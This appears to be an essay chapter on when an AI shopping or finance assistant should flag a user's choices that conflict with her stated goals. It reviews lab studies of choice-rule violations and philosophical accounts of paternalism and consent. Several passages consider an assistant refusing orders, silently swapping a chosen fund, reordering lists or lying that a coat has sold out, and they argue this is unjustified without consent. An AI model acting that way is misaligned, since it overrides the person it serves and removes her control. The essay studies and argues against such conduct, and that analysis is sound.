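Before an assistant can leave a decision to Dana, it has to notice that she has one to make and tell her about it. Economists have tested something similar in the laboratory. People say which rules they want their choices to obey, make choices that break those rules, and then see the rules and choices together. A rule that someone wants all her choices to obey is a higher-order preference, so these experiments test what people do when they find that their choices conflict with their higher-order preferences.

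### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They used six rules, or axioms, from the theory of rational choice. In the table, A, B and C are lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

| Rule | In plain words | People who accepted it | Violations in which they changed the choice to fit |
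|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A when only A and B are on offer | 83% | 78% |
| Dominance | If A gives a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, pick A | 90% | 29% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, still pick A when both are mixed with C in the same proportion | 83% | 34% |
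| Branch independence | If A and B share a part, don't switch when that part changes in the same way in both | 82% | 55% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, pick it every time | 85% | 79% |

Savage applied branch independence when he corrected his choice of gambles, and Morgenbesser broke the rule about irrelevant alternatives when he switched to blueberry pie.

Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles with a written description, but did not know which lotteries the circles stood for. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves. This could affect their pay, because the experimenters drew one decision at random at the end, and if it was an accepted rule, the participant played the lottery the rule picked.

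People might accept a rule just to please the experimenter or save themselves effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A. Participants accepted about 85% of the ordinary rules they were offered but only about 10% of these control rules.

They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because earlier studies found that people often break the rules in such cases. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't accepted it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. So people who wanted to obey a rule were no more likely to obey it, and an assistant that saw only their choices could not have told which rules each person wanted to follow.

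In the last stage, participants saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had accepted. For example, someone might pick a 20% chance of 10 dollars over a 40% chance of 6 dollars and a 20% chance of 7 dollars. Without the 7-dollar lottery, she might pick the 40% chance of 6 dollars. The screen showed her the rule and both choices, with a neutrally worded message that following the rule would have led to a different choice. She could change either choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Nothing on the screen favoured the rule over the choices, though changing nothing took the least effort.

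There were 468 such violations. In 47% of them people changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. They left the conflict unresolved in 37%, and in the other 3% they changed something but were still inconsistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once she understood what the rule and her choices implied. By this definition, nearly half of the violations were mistaken choices. With the control rules, people gave up the rule (35%) more often than they changed the choice (20%), so they were not simply changing their choices to match whatever rule they had accepted earlier.

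### What the replication found

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (*Reconsidering mistakes*, 2026) reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment. They objected that the original analysis gave more weight to people who broke many rules and to rules with more test questions, and that it treated several decisions by one person as independent. After they corrected for these problems as far as they could, people overall still changed their choices more often for ordinary rules than for control rules. But the difference was statistically significant for only two individual rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

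For some of the other four rules, there are too few data to draw a conclusion. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, but only 5% of participants had accepted its opposite, so there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare with. The evidence on independence is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment tested that rule on 500 people. Participants changed their choices in 31% of violations of independence and 31% of violations of its opposite.

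Bayle and colleagues suggest that people struggle with rules about mixtures of lotteries, and may not recognise a violation even when someone shows it to them. People may instead understand the independence rule and reject it. An assistant would need to explain the conflict better in the first case and drop the subject in the second, but it would see the same behaviour in both, because the user would change nothing.

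The new experiment tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives, on 451 Americans recruited online. Those who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule, which confirms that people treat the two rules differently. But the effect was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%, and most violations online went uncorrected.

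The acceptance rates also make it hard to rely on endorsements. In the new experiment, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted the control rule, its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both. In the laboratory, only 12% had accepted the control rule. Some of the online participants may have been inattentive, but many people are also inattentive when they set up an app. If an assistant asked new users whether they wanted their purchases to match their long-term goals, a "yes" would be weak evidence that they held such a standard.

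### Letting a "choice assistant" decide

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether people who break such rules would want to hand their choices to someone who follows them. In an experiment with 349 people in Bonn, they presented four of the six rules, each as a "choice assistant". In the two main versions, participants accepted the assistants' help in 61% of cases.

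Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In this example, one draw from 100 tickets determines the prize in both lotteries:

| | 18 tickets | 20 tickets | 42 tickets | 20 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of 30 euros, but Lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of 9 euros and Lottery 2 only 38%. Under the dominance rule, Lottery 1 is therefore the better choice. But a person who takes Lottery 1 and draws one of the last 20 tickets gets nothing, and may regret her choice because she knows Lottery 2 would have paid 30 euros. Choosing Lottery 2 avoids that regret and costs her 36 cents on average, which she may think is a fair price. According to regret theory, which allows for such feelings, choosing Lottery 2 for this reason isn't a mistake.

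Afterwards, participants could revise all their decisions, including choices that had obeyed the rules. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if she ended up not accepting the rule and still breaking it. With 237 people and four rules, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person had not broken the rule at first. About a quarter of all cases were clearly mistakes or clearly intentional violations, and roughly 70% of these were intentional.

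Only 29% of the intentional violations involved a change of mind about the rule, so the figure above doesn't show that people usually side with their choices over their own rules. In the rest, the person had declined the rule from the start, so her choice conflicted with the economists' standard but not with her own. An assistant that corrected her would be imposing someone else's standard, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

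A third version, with 112 people, is more informative about real conflicts because it displayed the lotteries as Nielsen and Rehbeck had. This table shows what people did after breaking a rule they had accepted:

| Experiment | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory, six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
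| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online, independence only | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Herweg and colleagues, third version, four rules | 95 | 11% | 36% | 52% |

In Bonn, people were about three times as likely to give up the rule as to change the choice, the reverse of the pattern in Ohio. The two experiments used different lotteries. The Bonn participants also saw all their choices under a rule at once, and "choice assistant" may sound less binding than "rule". Herweg and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell which of them mattered. But the results show that whether people give up the rule or change the choice can depend on details that an assistant's designer would have to settle.

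### Showing the choices without the rule

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, point out that a rule presented directly can look attractive in the abstract because it is simple, while the reasons for breaking it come to mind only in a particular case. Earlier experimenters had dealt with this by giving people arguments for and against the rule. Herweg and colleagues report that in a large experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, people systematically broke Savage's rule after reading the arguments, though they had not done so before. A later version of the Bonn paper, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), remarks that both approaches involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

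Benjamin and colleagues instead showed people their own conflicting choices without stating a rule. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. One screen might show a 50% chance of reaching a second stage, which then offered a 50% chance of a high income. Another would show this as a single 25% chance. If a student chose differently on the two screens, the program showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. If she said her choices should be the same, it asked which one better represented her preference. She could also keep both choices or reverse both.

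As a placebo test, the program also asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed, to see whether they would change their answers merely because they were questioned. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised only 1.9% of the matching pairs, compared with 46% of the conflicting ones. Over the two sessions, their conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible. They also made many fewer circular choices, in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

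One kind of conflict did not decline. Some students chose differently at age 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35, though the options at 50 were the same. The rate of this conflict was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some of these students may really have thought that a risk looks different to someone who gave up a sure thing to take it.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked some of the students for their reasons. When students revised a conflict, 46% of their answers were "I made a mistake when I first chose", and 38% were "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". The paper treats both as support for consistency, but the difference matters for an assistant. A student who gives the first answer has recognised an error, while one who gives the second may have formed a new preference under questioning, like Brown's lawyer who discovered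 that she wanted to paint.

The researchers also couldn't predict which of the two choices a student would keep. They had expected people to move towards the choice they made on the simpler screen, but found no sign of this. So if Dana gives different answers to a complicated question and a plain one, an assistant can't assume that her answer to the plain question is what she really wants.

Some evidence suggests that reconsidering brought the students closer to stable preferences. Their first choices in the two sessions matched 68% of the time, and their final choices matched 72% of the time. This is a small gain for a procedure that took about an hour each time, and the students were deciding about imaginary money they would spend more than forty years later. Benjamin and colleagues think the procedure is probably too long for actual financial advice.

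Benjamin and colleagues also criticized the word "but" in their own screen, which told students that they chose one option in one question, "but" the other option in another question. The word hints that something is wrong, so they recommend "and" for future experiments. An assistant could likewise tell Dana that she has asked to be reminded about saving and that she is about to order a coat for 200 dollars. If it mentions her savings goal, it should also mention any reason she has given for buying the coat, such as that her old one no longer keeps her warm. Otherwise it repeats the fault that Benjamin and colleagues found in stating a rule by itself.

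### Conflicts that people leave standing

When a user's choice breaks her own rule, an assistant could always assume that the choice is the mistake. Judged by what people did in the three experiments in the table, it would have been right in 47%, 31% and 11% of cases. If it had always assumed the rule was the mistake, it would have been right in 13%, 24% and 36%. Neither policy would have been right half the time in any of the experiments, largely because so many people changed nothing.

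Some of the people who left conflicts unresolved were probably tired. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. But in another version, in which people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. Others may not have understood the explanation. A conflict left unresolved for either reason may still involve a mistake, which the person might correct on another day.

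Benjamin and colleagues' students often had a reason for keeping conflicting choices, though. In 57% of their answers, they said the situations were different enough to justify it, and in another 25% they said some of the options were equally good to them. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a person can reasonably keep both a general rule and a particular choice that conflicts with it. For example, someone who believes in keeping promises doesn't have to give up that belief because she once broke a lunch date to visit a friend in hospital.

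People may also resolve a conflict by adding something new. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), 62 people explained inconsistent statements about everyday events. All of them found explanations easily, and the explanations tended to change more of their beliefs than consistency required. The experiment concerned beliefs and asked for explanations, so it doesn't show that people would do this with preferences unprompted. But Dana could easily do it. She might say that her wish to save was never about things she will wear for ten winters. This would make her standard more precise, and an assistant that let her choose only between the standard and the coat would miss it.

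A person who changes her choice may just be deferring to the rule. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people also took a test of whether they notice that a tempting answer is wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of cases and gave up the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores were about as likely to give up the rule (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret this cautiously, but one possibility is that people who were less sure of their choices were glad to defer to the rule.

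A conflict can be enough to show that Dana's preference fails a standard she endorses, which is the second premise of the argument for correction, but it doesn't show that she sides with the standard over the preference, which is the third. An assistant should therefore record a conflict separately from any judgment that she made a mistake, and wait for her answer before deciding whether to revise the preference or the standard. She may sometimes have no answer, as we would expect if she has no inner rational agent with a complete set of preferences.

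Unlike the conflicts in the lottery experiments, where people were told the prizes and probabilities, Dana's conflict over the fund comes from a false belief about the options. The published fee shows which side of the conflict is wrong.

### Deciding whether to speak up

The experimenters could detect every violation because they had written both the rules and the lotteries. An assistant has to work from remarks such as "I want to be someone who saves", which do not specify what purchases to avoid, so it will miss some mistakes and flag some requests that contain none.

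Suppose that 10% of Dana's requests rest on a mistake that she would want corrected. The assistant's detector catches 80% of these, and wrongly flags 10% of her other requests. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests on a mistake | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Doesn't | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flags are right, or 47%. Sound requests are nine times as common as mistaken ones, so the detector's low error rate on them still produces more false alarms than correct flags.

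Catching every mistake would raise the share of correct flags only to 100 out of 190, or 53%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 2% of sound requests would raise it to 80 out of 98, or 82%. The share also depends heavily on how common mistakes are. If only 1% of requests rested on a mistake, 8 of the original detector's roughly 107 flags would be correct, or 7%. The same detector could therefore be useful when people choose investments, where they often overlook fees, but a nuisance when they order groceries.

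Whether 47% is good enough depends on the stakes. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) discusses how software can combine automated help with a user's direct control, using as its example LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. Horvitz's approach weighs the expected benefits of acting against the expected drawbacks. Mutlu, in a university lecture on the timing of such help, presents this approach as the foundation for systems that act without being asked.

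Let *p* be the probability that Dana's request rests on a mistake she would want corrected. Let *b* be the benefit to her of a correct flag and *c* the cost to her of a wrong one, both compared with saying nothing. The expected gain from speaking up is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is positive when *pb* + *pc* is greater than *c*, so the assistant should speak up when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

With the fund, a correct flag could leave Dana with over 5,000 dollars more in twenty years. Say this is worth 1,000 dollars to her now, and that reading an unnecessary message about fees is as bad for her as losing 5 dollars. The threshold is 5/1,005, or about 0.5%, so the assistant should mention the fee even if it thinks a mistake is unlikely.

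Suppose a correct flag about the coat is worth 20 dollars to her, and a wrong one irritates her as much as losing 10 dollars would. The threshold is then 10/(20 + 10), or 33%, so a flag with a 47% chance of being right is worth raising. If she hates being questioned about clothes and a wrong flag is as bad for her as losing 30 dollars, the threshold rises to 30/(20 + 30), or 60%, and the assistant should keep quiet.

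*b* should measure the benefit of raising the matter, which is smaller than the benefit of a corrected choice if Dana sometimes ignores good advice. If she would ignore half of the correct flags about coats, *b* falls from 20 dollars to 10. With *c* at 10, the threshold becomes 50%, and the 47% flag no longer passes. If Dana tires of flags, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants seem to have tired of revising, each wrong flag also makes her less likely to read the next one, and *c* should include that loss.

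The formula assumes that each request either rests on a mistake or doesn't. But Dana's remark and her order can conflict without either being a mistake. A message telling her she made one would then be wrong, but one that puts the remark and the order side by side may still be useful, because she might want to refine what she meant by saving. So some conflicts may be worth raising in neutral wording even if they aren't worth raising as corrections.

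Dana can help the assistant estimate *b* and *c* by saying how sure it should be before it interrupts her. If she asks it to speak up only when it is at least 90% sure, she is treating a wrong flag as nine times as bad as a correct one is good. That may be true of coats, but if she had only coats in mind, the same threshold would stop the assistant from mentioning a possible error about the fund's fee, which she would almost certainly want to know.

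## When correction becomes paternalism

Since Dana would almost certainly want to know the fund's fee, an assistant should mention it. Whether it may go further depends on premise 5 of the argument for correction, that serving a person's own will is not paternalistic. Testing that premise requires a more exact account of paternalism.

### Dworkin's three conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by failing to do it, when

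1. this interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
2. the first party does it without the other's consent, and
3. the first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

Telling Dana that her fund charges 1.5% does not interfere with her, because she can still buy it. Dworkin makes the same point about warning labels on cigarettes. But he considers it interference to withhold information that a person has a right to. An assistant that noticed the fee and kept quiet to spare Dana the worry would therefore come closer to paternalism than one that told her. Buying a cheaper rival instead of the fund she named would interfere, because it would take the decision from her, even if she would have chosen the rival herself.

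Reminding Dana of her savings goal leaves her free to order the coat, but falsely telling her it has sold out interferes with her choice. Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases of interference. Refusing to place the order is harder to classify. Dworkin discusses a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves the money to another child, to use in the first child's interests. The first child has no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father doesn't seem to interfere with anything. But Dana's savings are already hers, and the assistant handles them on her instructions. If it refused an ordinary purchase, it would withhold something she has a claim to, although she could still order the coat from the shop's website herself.

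An assistant can act without a person's consent and still not act against their wishes, because someone who is unaware of an act neither agrees nor objects to it. If the assistant quietly moved cheaper coats to the top of the list, it would meet the second condition even if Dana wouldn't have minded. When she said she wants to be someone who saves, she didn't give it permission to reorder lists or refuse orders. She also hasn't said whether it may replace one fund with another.

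The third condition is the biggest problem for premise 5, because it covers acts meant to promote a person's values. An assistant that holds back the coat because Dana values saving meets this condition, while a bank that blocks the payment only to avoid a loss from a stolen card does not.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe calls paternalism internal when the person's judgment is mistaken by a standard within her own evaluative point of view, which may include her "true" or "ideal" self, and external when the standard comes entirely from outside. An assistant that overrides Dana by her own standard, without her consent, practises internal paternalism, so Premise 5 is false as it stands. A correction meant for Dana's good can avoid being paternalistic only if it doesn't interfere with her or she consents to it.

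### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) described a man about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thought that anyone could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. For Mill, liberty means doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to end up in the water.

This permission is narrow. If the bridge is only risky, nobody but the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious and people in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting properly. People are at least a little excited about most things they want, so if the last exception were wide enough to cover Dana's midnight shopping, it would leave little of the rule.

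The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's position in *Harm to Self* (1986), which distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would interfere only to make sure a person's choice is voluntary and informed. In Dworkin's version of Mill's bridge example, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knew about the danger, then let him cross if he did and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Feinberg doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism, because a choice that comes from ignorance may not express the person's own will.

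Dana and her assistant share a language, so it can tell her the fee. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, include this point in a test for justified paternalism. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards the downtown train, and his friend drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because his friend knows what he would choose by his own considered values, he lacks a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and the burden on him is proportionate to what he would lose. Stopping the whole train would have been disproportionate.

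An assistant in conversation with its user can nearly always tell her the fact, so it will seldom pass this test. But suppose Dana schedules the purchase for this afternoon and boards a long flight, and only then does the assistant discover the fee. Waiting a day for her answer would cost her less than $1.50 in expected growth, while the cheaper fund would leave her over $5,000 better off in twenty years. Holding the order would be reasonable. If she could sell the fund later at no cost, however, the assistant would have no need to interfere, because it could buy the fund as instructed and tell her about the fee when she landed.

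Stating a fact is also the easiest correction to justify because it requires little knowledge of the user. The assistant can tell Dana about the fees because she might care about them, even without information about how she weighs them against other things. If she does care, knowing about the fees makes her choice more clearly her own, and otherwise she loses only a few seconds.

Mill held that the law could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. This isn't true of all facts, since some people decline to learn things that bear on their choices. If Dana has asked the assistant not to mention fees, mentioning them overrides her decision about what to hear, even though she can still buy the fund. The wording of a true statement can also influence a choice. People are more likely to accept an operation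 if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An assistant that picked the wording most likely to put Dana off the fund would be trying to influence her decision as well as informing her.

Giving Dana a missing fact would not settle the question of the coat. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere when the ends are mistaken. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window expecting to float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Dana's fund is a poor means to an end she already has. But she may want the coat as much as she wants to save, and if so, a weak paternalist has no clear reason to interfere with that choice.

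### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) proposed steering people without removing any options, for instance by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. It required that the steering leave people better off "as judged by themselves", which is close to the standard an assistant would apply to Dana.

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", but the economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, objects that this phrase has two meanings. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he explains that it sometimes refers to what a person would choose with full information and no errors. He imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes he is eating sensibly. Experts may think a better-informed Bill would eat less fat, but Bill himself has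 made no such judgment, so a nudge would act on the experts' judgment. At other times the phrase refers to a judgment that people really make but fail to act on. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were finishing before the meal, and they thanked him immediately. Sugden agrees that the guests wanted this, but thinks such cases are much less common than the ones Thaler and Sunstein have in mind.

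In this respect, Dana is more like Bill than like the guests, because she thinks she has chosen her fund well. An assistant that switched her to another fund couldn't claim to be acting on a judgment she had made, but telling her the fee would let her judge the fund for herself.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the phrase "as judged by themselves" was meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism, since he and Thaler accept a mild form of it. He thinks the standard works well for people with clear prior preferences, such as a heart patient who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his medicine, and for people who know they lack self-control, such as a smoker who wants to quit. It works less well when the nudge creates the preference. In Sunstein's example, Mary is equally content with a cheap or an expensive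 health plan, as long as it is the default. Her judgment can't determine which default to set, so Sunstein would look at her welfare directly or at what informed people choose. He adds that the standard still rules out any default she would dislike.

Sugden (2017), in the rejoinder *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that even approval after the event stays fixed. Thomas, another of Sunstein's characters, agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden supposes that shortly before surgery Thomas reads a website that stresses the operation's risks, and wishes he had refused. Similarly, Dana might thank the assistant at breakfast for talking her out of the coat, but regret it on the first cold day.

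Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about whether GPS devices are paternalistic. Sunstein calls them paternalistic about means, since they are supposed to find a better route to the driver's destination than she would. Sugden answers that if all voluntarily hired expertise is paternalistic, the word loses any useful meaning. Dworkin's conditions for paternalism support Sugden, because the driver asks for the route and can ignore it. This helps the case for correction by an AI, because if Dana asks her assistant to check her purchases against her savings goal, its warnings are a service she requested.

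### Respecting choices as well as preferences

In Mill's bridge example, the man's choice to cross carries no weight once it conflicts with his desire not to fall. Grill thinks Mill dismisses the choice too quickly. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, a colleague has good reason to step in, but it would be somewhat disrespectful to take the wrap from his tray and replace it with a hummus one. Swapping a hummus wrap he chose for another would also show a lack of respect, even if he had no preference between them. Grill concludes that choices deserve respect in themselves, and that preferences do too, with some priority for those that are informed and coherent.

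On this view, there is a moral reason not to silently replace Dana's fund, even if she would have approved. Grill thinks other reasons sometimes outweigh it. He imagines a man who believes that crossing the bridge is the only way to save his family, when nothing can save them. Given what the man believes, his strongest preference favours letting him cross. Grill would give priority to the man's wish to survive, because that wish can still come true. Grill offers no formula for weighing choices against preferences, and doubts that a principled one exists. His view still gives an assistant a reason to tell Dana about the fee, since her choice will then probably match her preferences.

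Grill goes further than Mill or Feinberg in one respect, because he sees a reason to stop even a man who has been warned that a bridge is unsafe and decides to cross it anyway. He argues that the man's preference against interference is only one of many, and that his wish to stay alive is probably stronger. But we don't normally decide whether someone has given permission by adding up their preferences. If Dana tells the assistant to leave her order alone, her wish for larger savings may be a reason to change the order, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to do so.

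Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, model how an outsider could correct a person's choice by that person's own standards. People have a few terminal goals, such as a long and healthy life, which are too complex to consult at every meal, so they adopt simpler instrumental goals, such as eating vegetables. Their preferences in a given situation come from the instrumental goals that matter there. Alfons, who wants both health and friends, eats fast food when his friends do. This may be his best choice in the circumstances and still harm his health. Krautwurm and Wichardt argue that his long-term behaviour reveals his terminal goals, so nudging him on the basis of those goals doesn't impose outside values.

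But a terminal goal need not be a higher-order preference. Alfons can want to live long without having any view about his liking for chips. The model also relies on inferring goals from behaviour. Krautwurm and Wichardt recommend averaging over many contexts, because a calm interview is only one context, and people may describe themselves flatteringly in it. The average might describe Alfons well, but if a man smokes everywhere he goes and wishes he didn't, it would miss that wish.

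Krautwurm and Wichardt acknowledge that estimates of people's goals will contain errors and that people may resent the help. In their model, a person always believes she is choosing the best available option, so she can recognise the benefit of an intervention only afterwards. They present the model as a possible justification for paternalism, but it doesn't show that Alfons has agreed to anything.

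### Three kinds of consent

A higher-order preference is not consent, because a preference is a state of mind and consent is something a person gives. A woman who would love a blue kitchen hasn't given the neighbour who waters her plants permission to paint it. A person can also consent without having the preference, as when a patient signs the form for an operation she dreads. Consent covers particular acts by a particular party, and the person who gives it can usually withdraw it. A user who tells an AI "I want to be someone who saves" hasn't authorised any particular act, while one who says "If I order clothes for more than 100 dollars after eleven at night, hold the order until nine" has authorised the AI to delay those orders.

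An assistant might claim any of three kinds of consent from Dana:

| Consent | What Dana does | How she can correct the assistant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Makes a rule for later | Changes the rule at a calmer time | She may not have foreseen tonight |
| Present | Answers yes or no now | Changes her answer | She may answer hastily, or in a mood she distrusts |
| Hypothetical | Nothing | She can't, if the assistant dismisses her objections as part of the problem | The assistant supplies her answer |

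People can consent in advance through a Ulysses contract, which binds their later self. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and not to release him however much he begged. London and Heidari describe a modern version in which people install software before a night out so that they can't send emails while drunk. They consider it permissible because users set it up themselves to prevent behaviour they can foresee, and the restriction is limited in duration and extent.

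When Dana demands her coat at midnight, she is trying to withdraw her earlier consent to the rule. The assistant may hold her to the rule if she told it beforehand to expect this demand and ignore it. Otherwise it should follow her latest instruction, though it can remind her of the rule. If her old coat was stolen this evening and snow is due tomorrow, she probably did not mean the rule to apply tonight.

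Mill would not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man gives up all future use of the liberty that was the reason for respecting his contracts. A spending rule that Dana could never repeal would have the same fault on a much smaller scale, but a rule that lapses at nine and that she can repeal at breakfast does not.

A user can also forbid interference in advance. Many Jehovah's Witnesses carry cards refusing blood transfusions. Grill thinks these refusals deserve respect, though he notes that a Witness may have refused under pressure or changed his mind since. If Dana has told the assistant never to question what she spends on clothes, that instruction has the same authority as an instruction to hold her orders.

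It is uncertain how many people want to bind themselves. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden replies that this sets the bar very low, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He suggests counting the people who use devices such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. Over a year, that could add up to nearly 6% of users if nobody used the button twice, and fewer if some did. Many gamblers may have no problem to control, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, admitting to weak self-control is much easier than accepting a restraint, and an assistant shouldn't treat the admission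 as permission to impose one.

Asking for Dana's consent now avoids having to choose between her earlier and later preferences. The assistant states the fee and asks whether she still wants the fund. She may click "yes" just to dismiss the message, but she has at least had the chance to refuse. With the coat, the assistant can ask whether she would like to wait until morning. If she says no, it has her actual answer, even if she might have answered differently the next day.

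Hypothetical consent is what an idealised Dana, calm and fully informed, would agree to. Dworkin describes a view on which paternalism is justified when everyone would agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, we know that we are liable to depression, so we might all agree to brief interventions against suicide. Similarly, when patients can't decide for themselves, those who decide for them often try to make the choice the patient would have made by her own values. In such cases, what a person would have agreed to can be a good reason to act. But she still hasn't agreed, just as Dana hasn't signed a contract merely because someone correctly predicts that she would.

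Another reason hypothetical consent is the weakest kind is that an assistant relying on what an ideal Dana would say can attribute any objection from the actual Dana to the impulse it is trying to correct. If it relied on her actual words, she could tell it that it had misunderstood.

### Coercion in the name of a "real" self

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described the political version of this danger in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He argued that people who think of freedom as self-mastery tend to divide a person into a rational, far-sighted "real" self and a lower, impulsive self. Others can then claim to know what the real self wants and coerce the actual person in its name. Berlin accepted that coercion may sometimes benefit someone who can't see her own good. He objected to the further claim that, because her real self has willed it, she is not being coerced. He called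 this a "monstrous impersonation" because it treats what a person would choose if she were different as what she does choose.

Premise 5 would let an assistant that blocks Dana's order make the same argument, telling her that her will is to save and so nobody has interfered with her. Blocking a coat order is trivial compared with what Berlin feared from governments, but a single assistant may serve millions of people. If it is wrong about what they really want, it could restrict all of them while assuring each one that she wanted the restriction herself.

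Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that Dana herself expressed the wish to save and can take it back. Ignoring the wish is not neutral either. An assistant that always follows her latest click puts her midnight preferences ahead of her morning ones, and the shop's designers have already worked hard to encourage the midnight ones. People also freely delegate some of their judgment, and someone who hires a trainer to push her through the last ten minutes of a run does not lose her liberty by doing so.

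This reply works as long as Dana has actually given the permission the assistant relies on. The runner gave permission when she hired her trainer, but a stranger could not justify pushing her to run by pointing out that she had once said she wanted to be fit. Premise 5 should therefore say that it is not paternalistic to leave a person's choice free, or to act within permission she has given. Higher-order preferences have a smaller role in this version of the argument, but they still help the assistant judge which facts Dana would want to hear and which rules to offer her.

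An assistant could apply the revised premise to a single response as follows.

1. Does the response leave Dana as free as before to get what she asked for, without hiding anything from her? If so, it is not paternalistic, unless she has asked the assistant to keep such remarks to itself.
2. If the response changes, hides, delays or refuses something, has she agreed to this, either now or in a rule that covers the case? If so, the assistant may go ahead within the limits she set.
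3. If she hasn't agreed, can the assistant ask her first? If so, it should ask and follow her answer.
4. If it can't reach her in time, does she lack a fact that would almost certainly reverse her choice, and would she suffer a serious loss that is hard to undo? If so, the assistant may take the mildest step that keeps the matter open, and should tell her as soon as it can and let her decide.
5. In all other cases, it should do what she asked, unless it has reasons unrelated to her own good, such as harm to someone else.

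Only the fourth step allows interference without consent, and that interference must be soft. Stating the fund's fee and then following Dana's decision passes at the first step. Buying the cheaper fund without asking her fails at the third. Holding the coat order until morning passes at the second step if she made a rule requiring the delay. Without such a rule, it fails even if she sincerely wants to save.

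The first step will sometimes need judgment, because an assistant can restrict Dana's freedom by small degrees. Mill thought that a tax meant only to make alcohol harder to obtain differed from a ban only in degree. Answering a single question before the order goes through takes Dana a few seconds. If the assistant asked her to confirm five times, or repeated the same reminder every night after she had told it to stop, ordering could become so tiresome that the effect would be much the same as a refusal.

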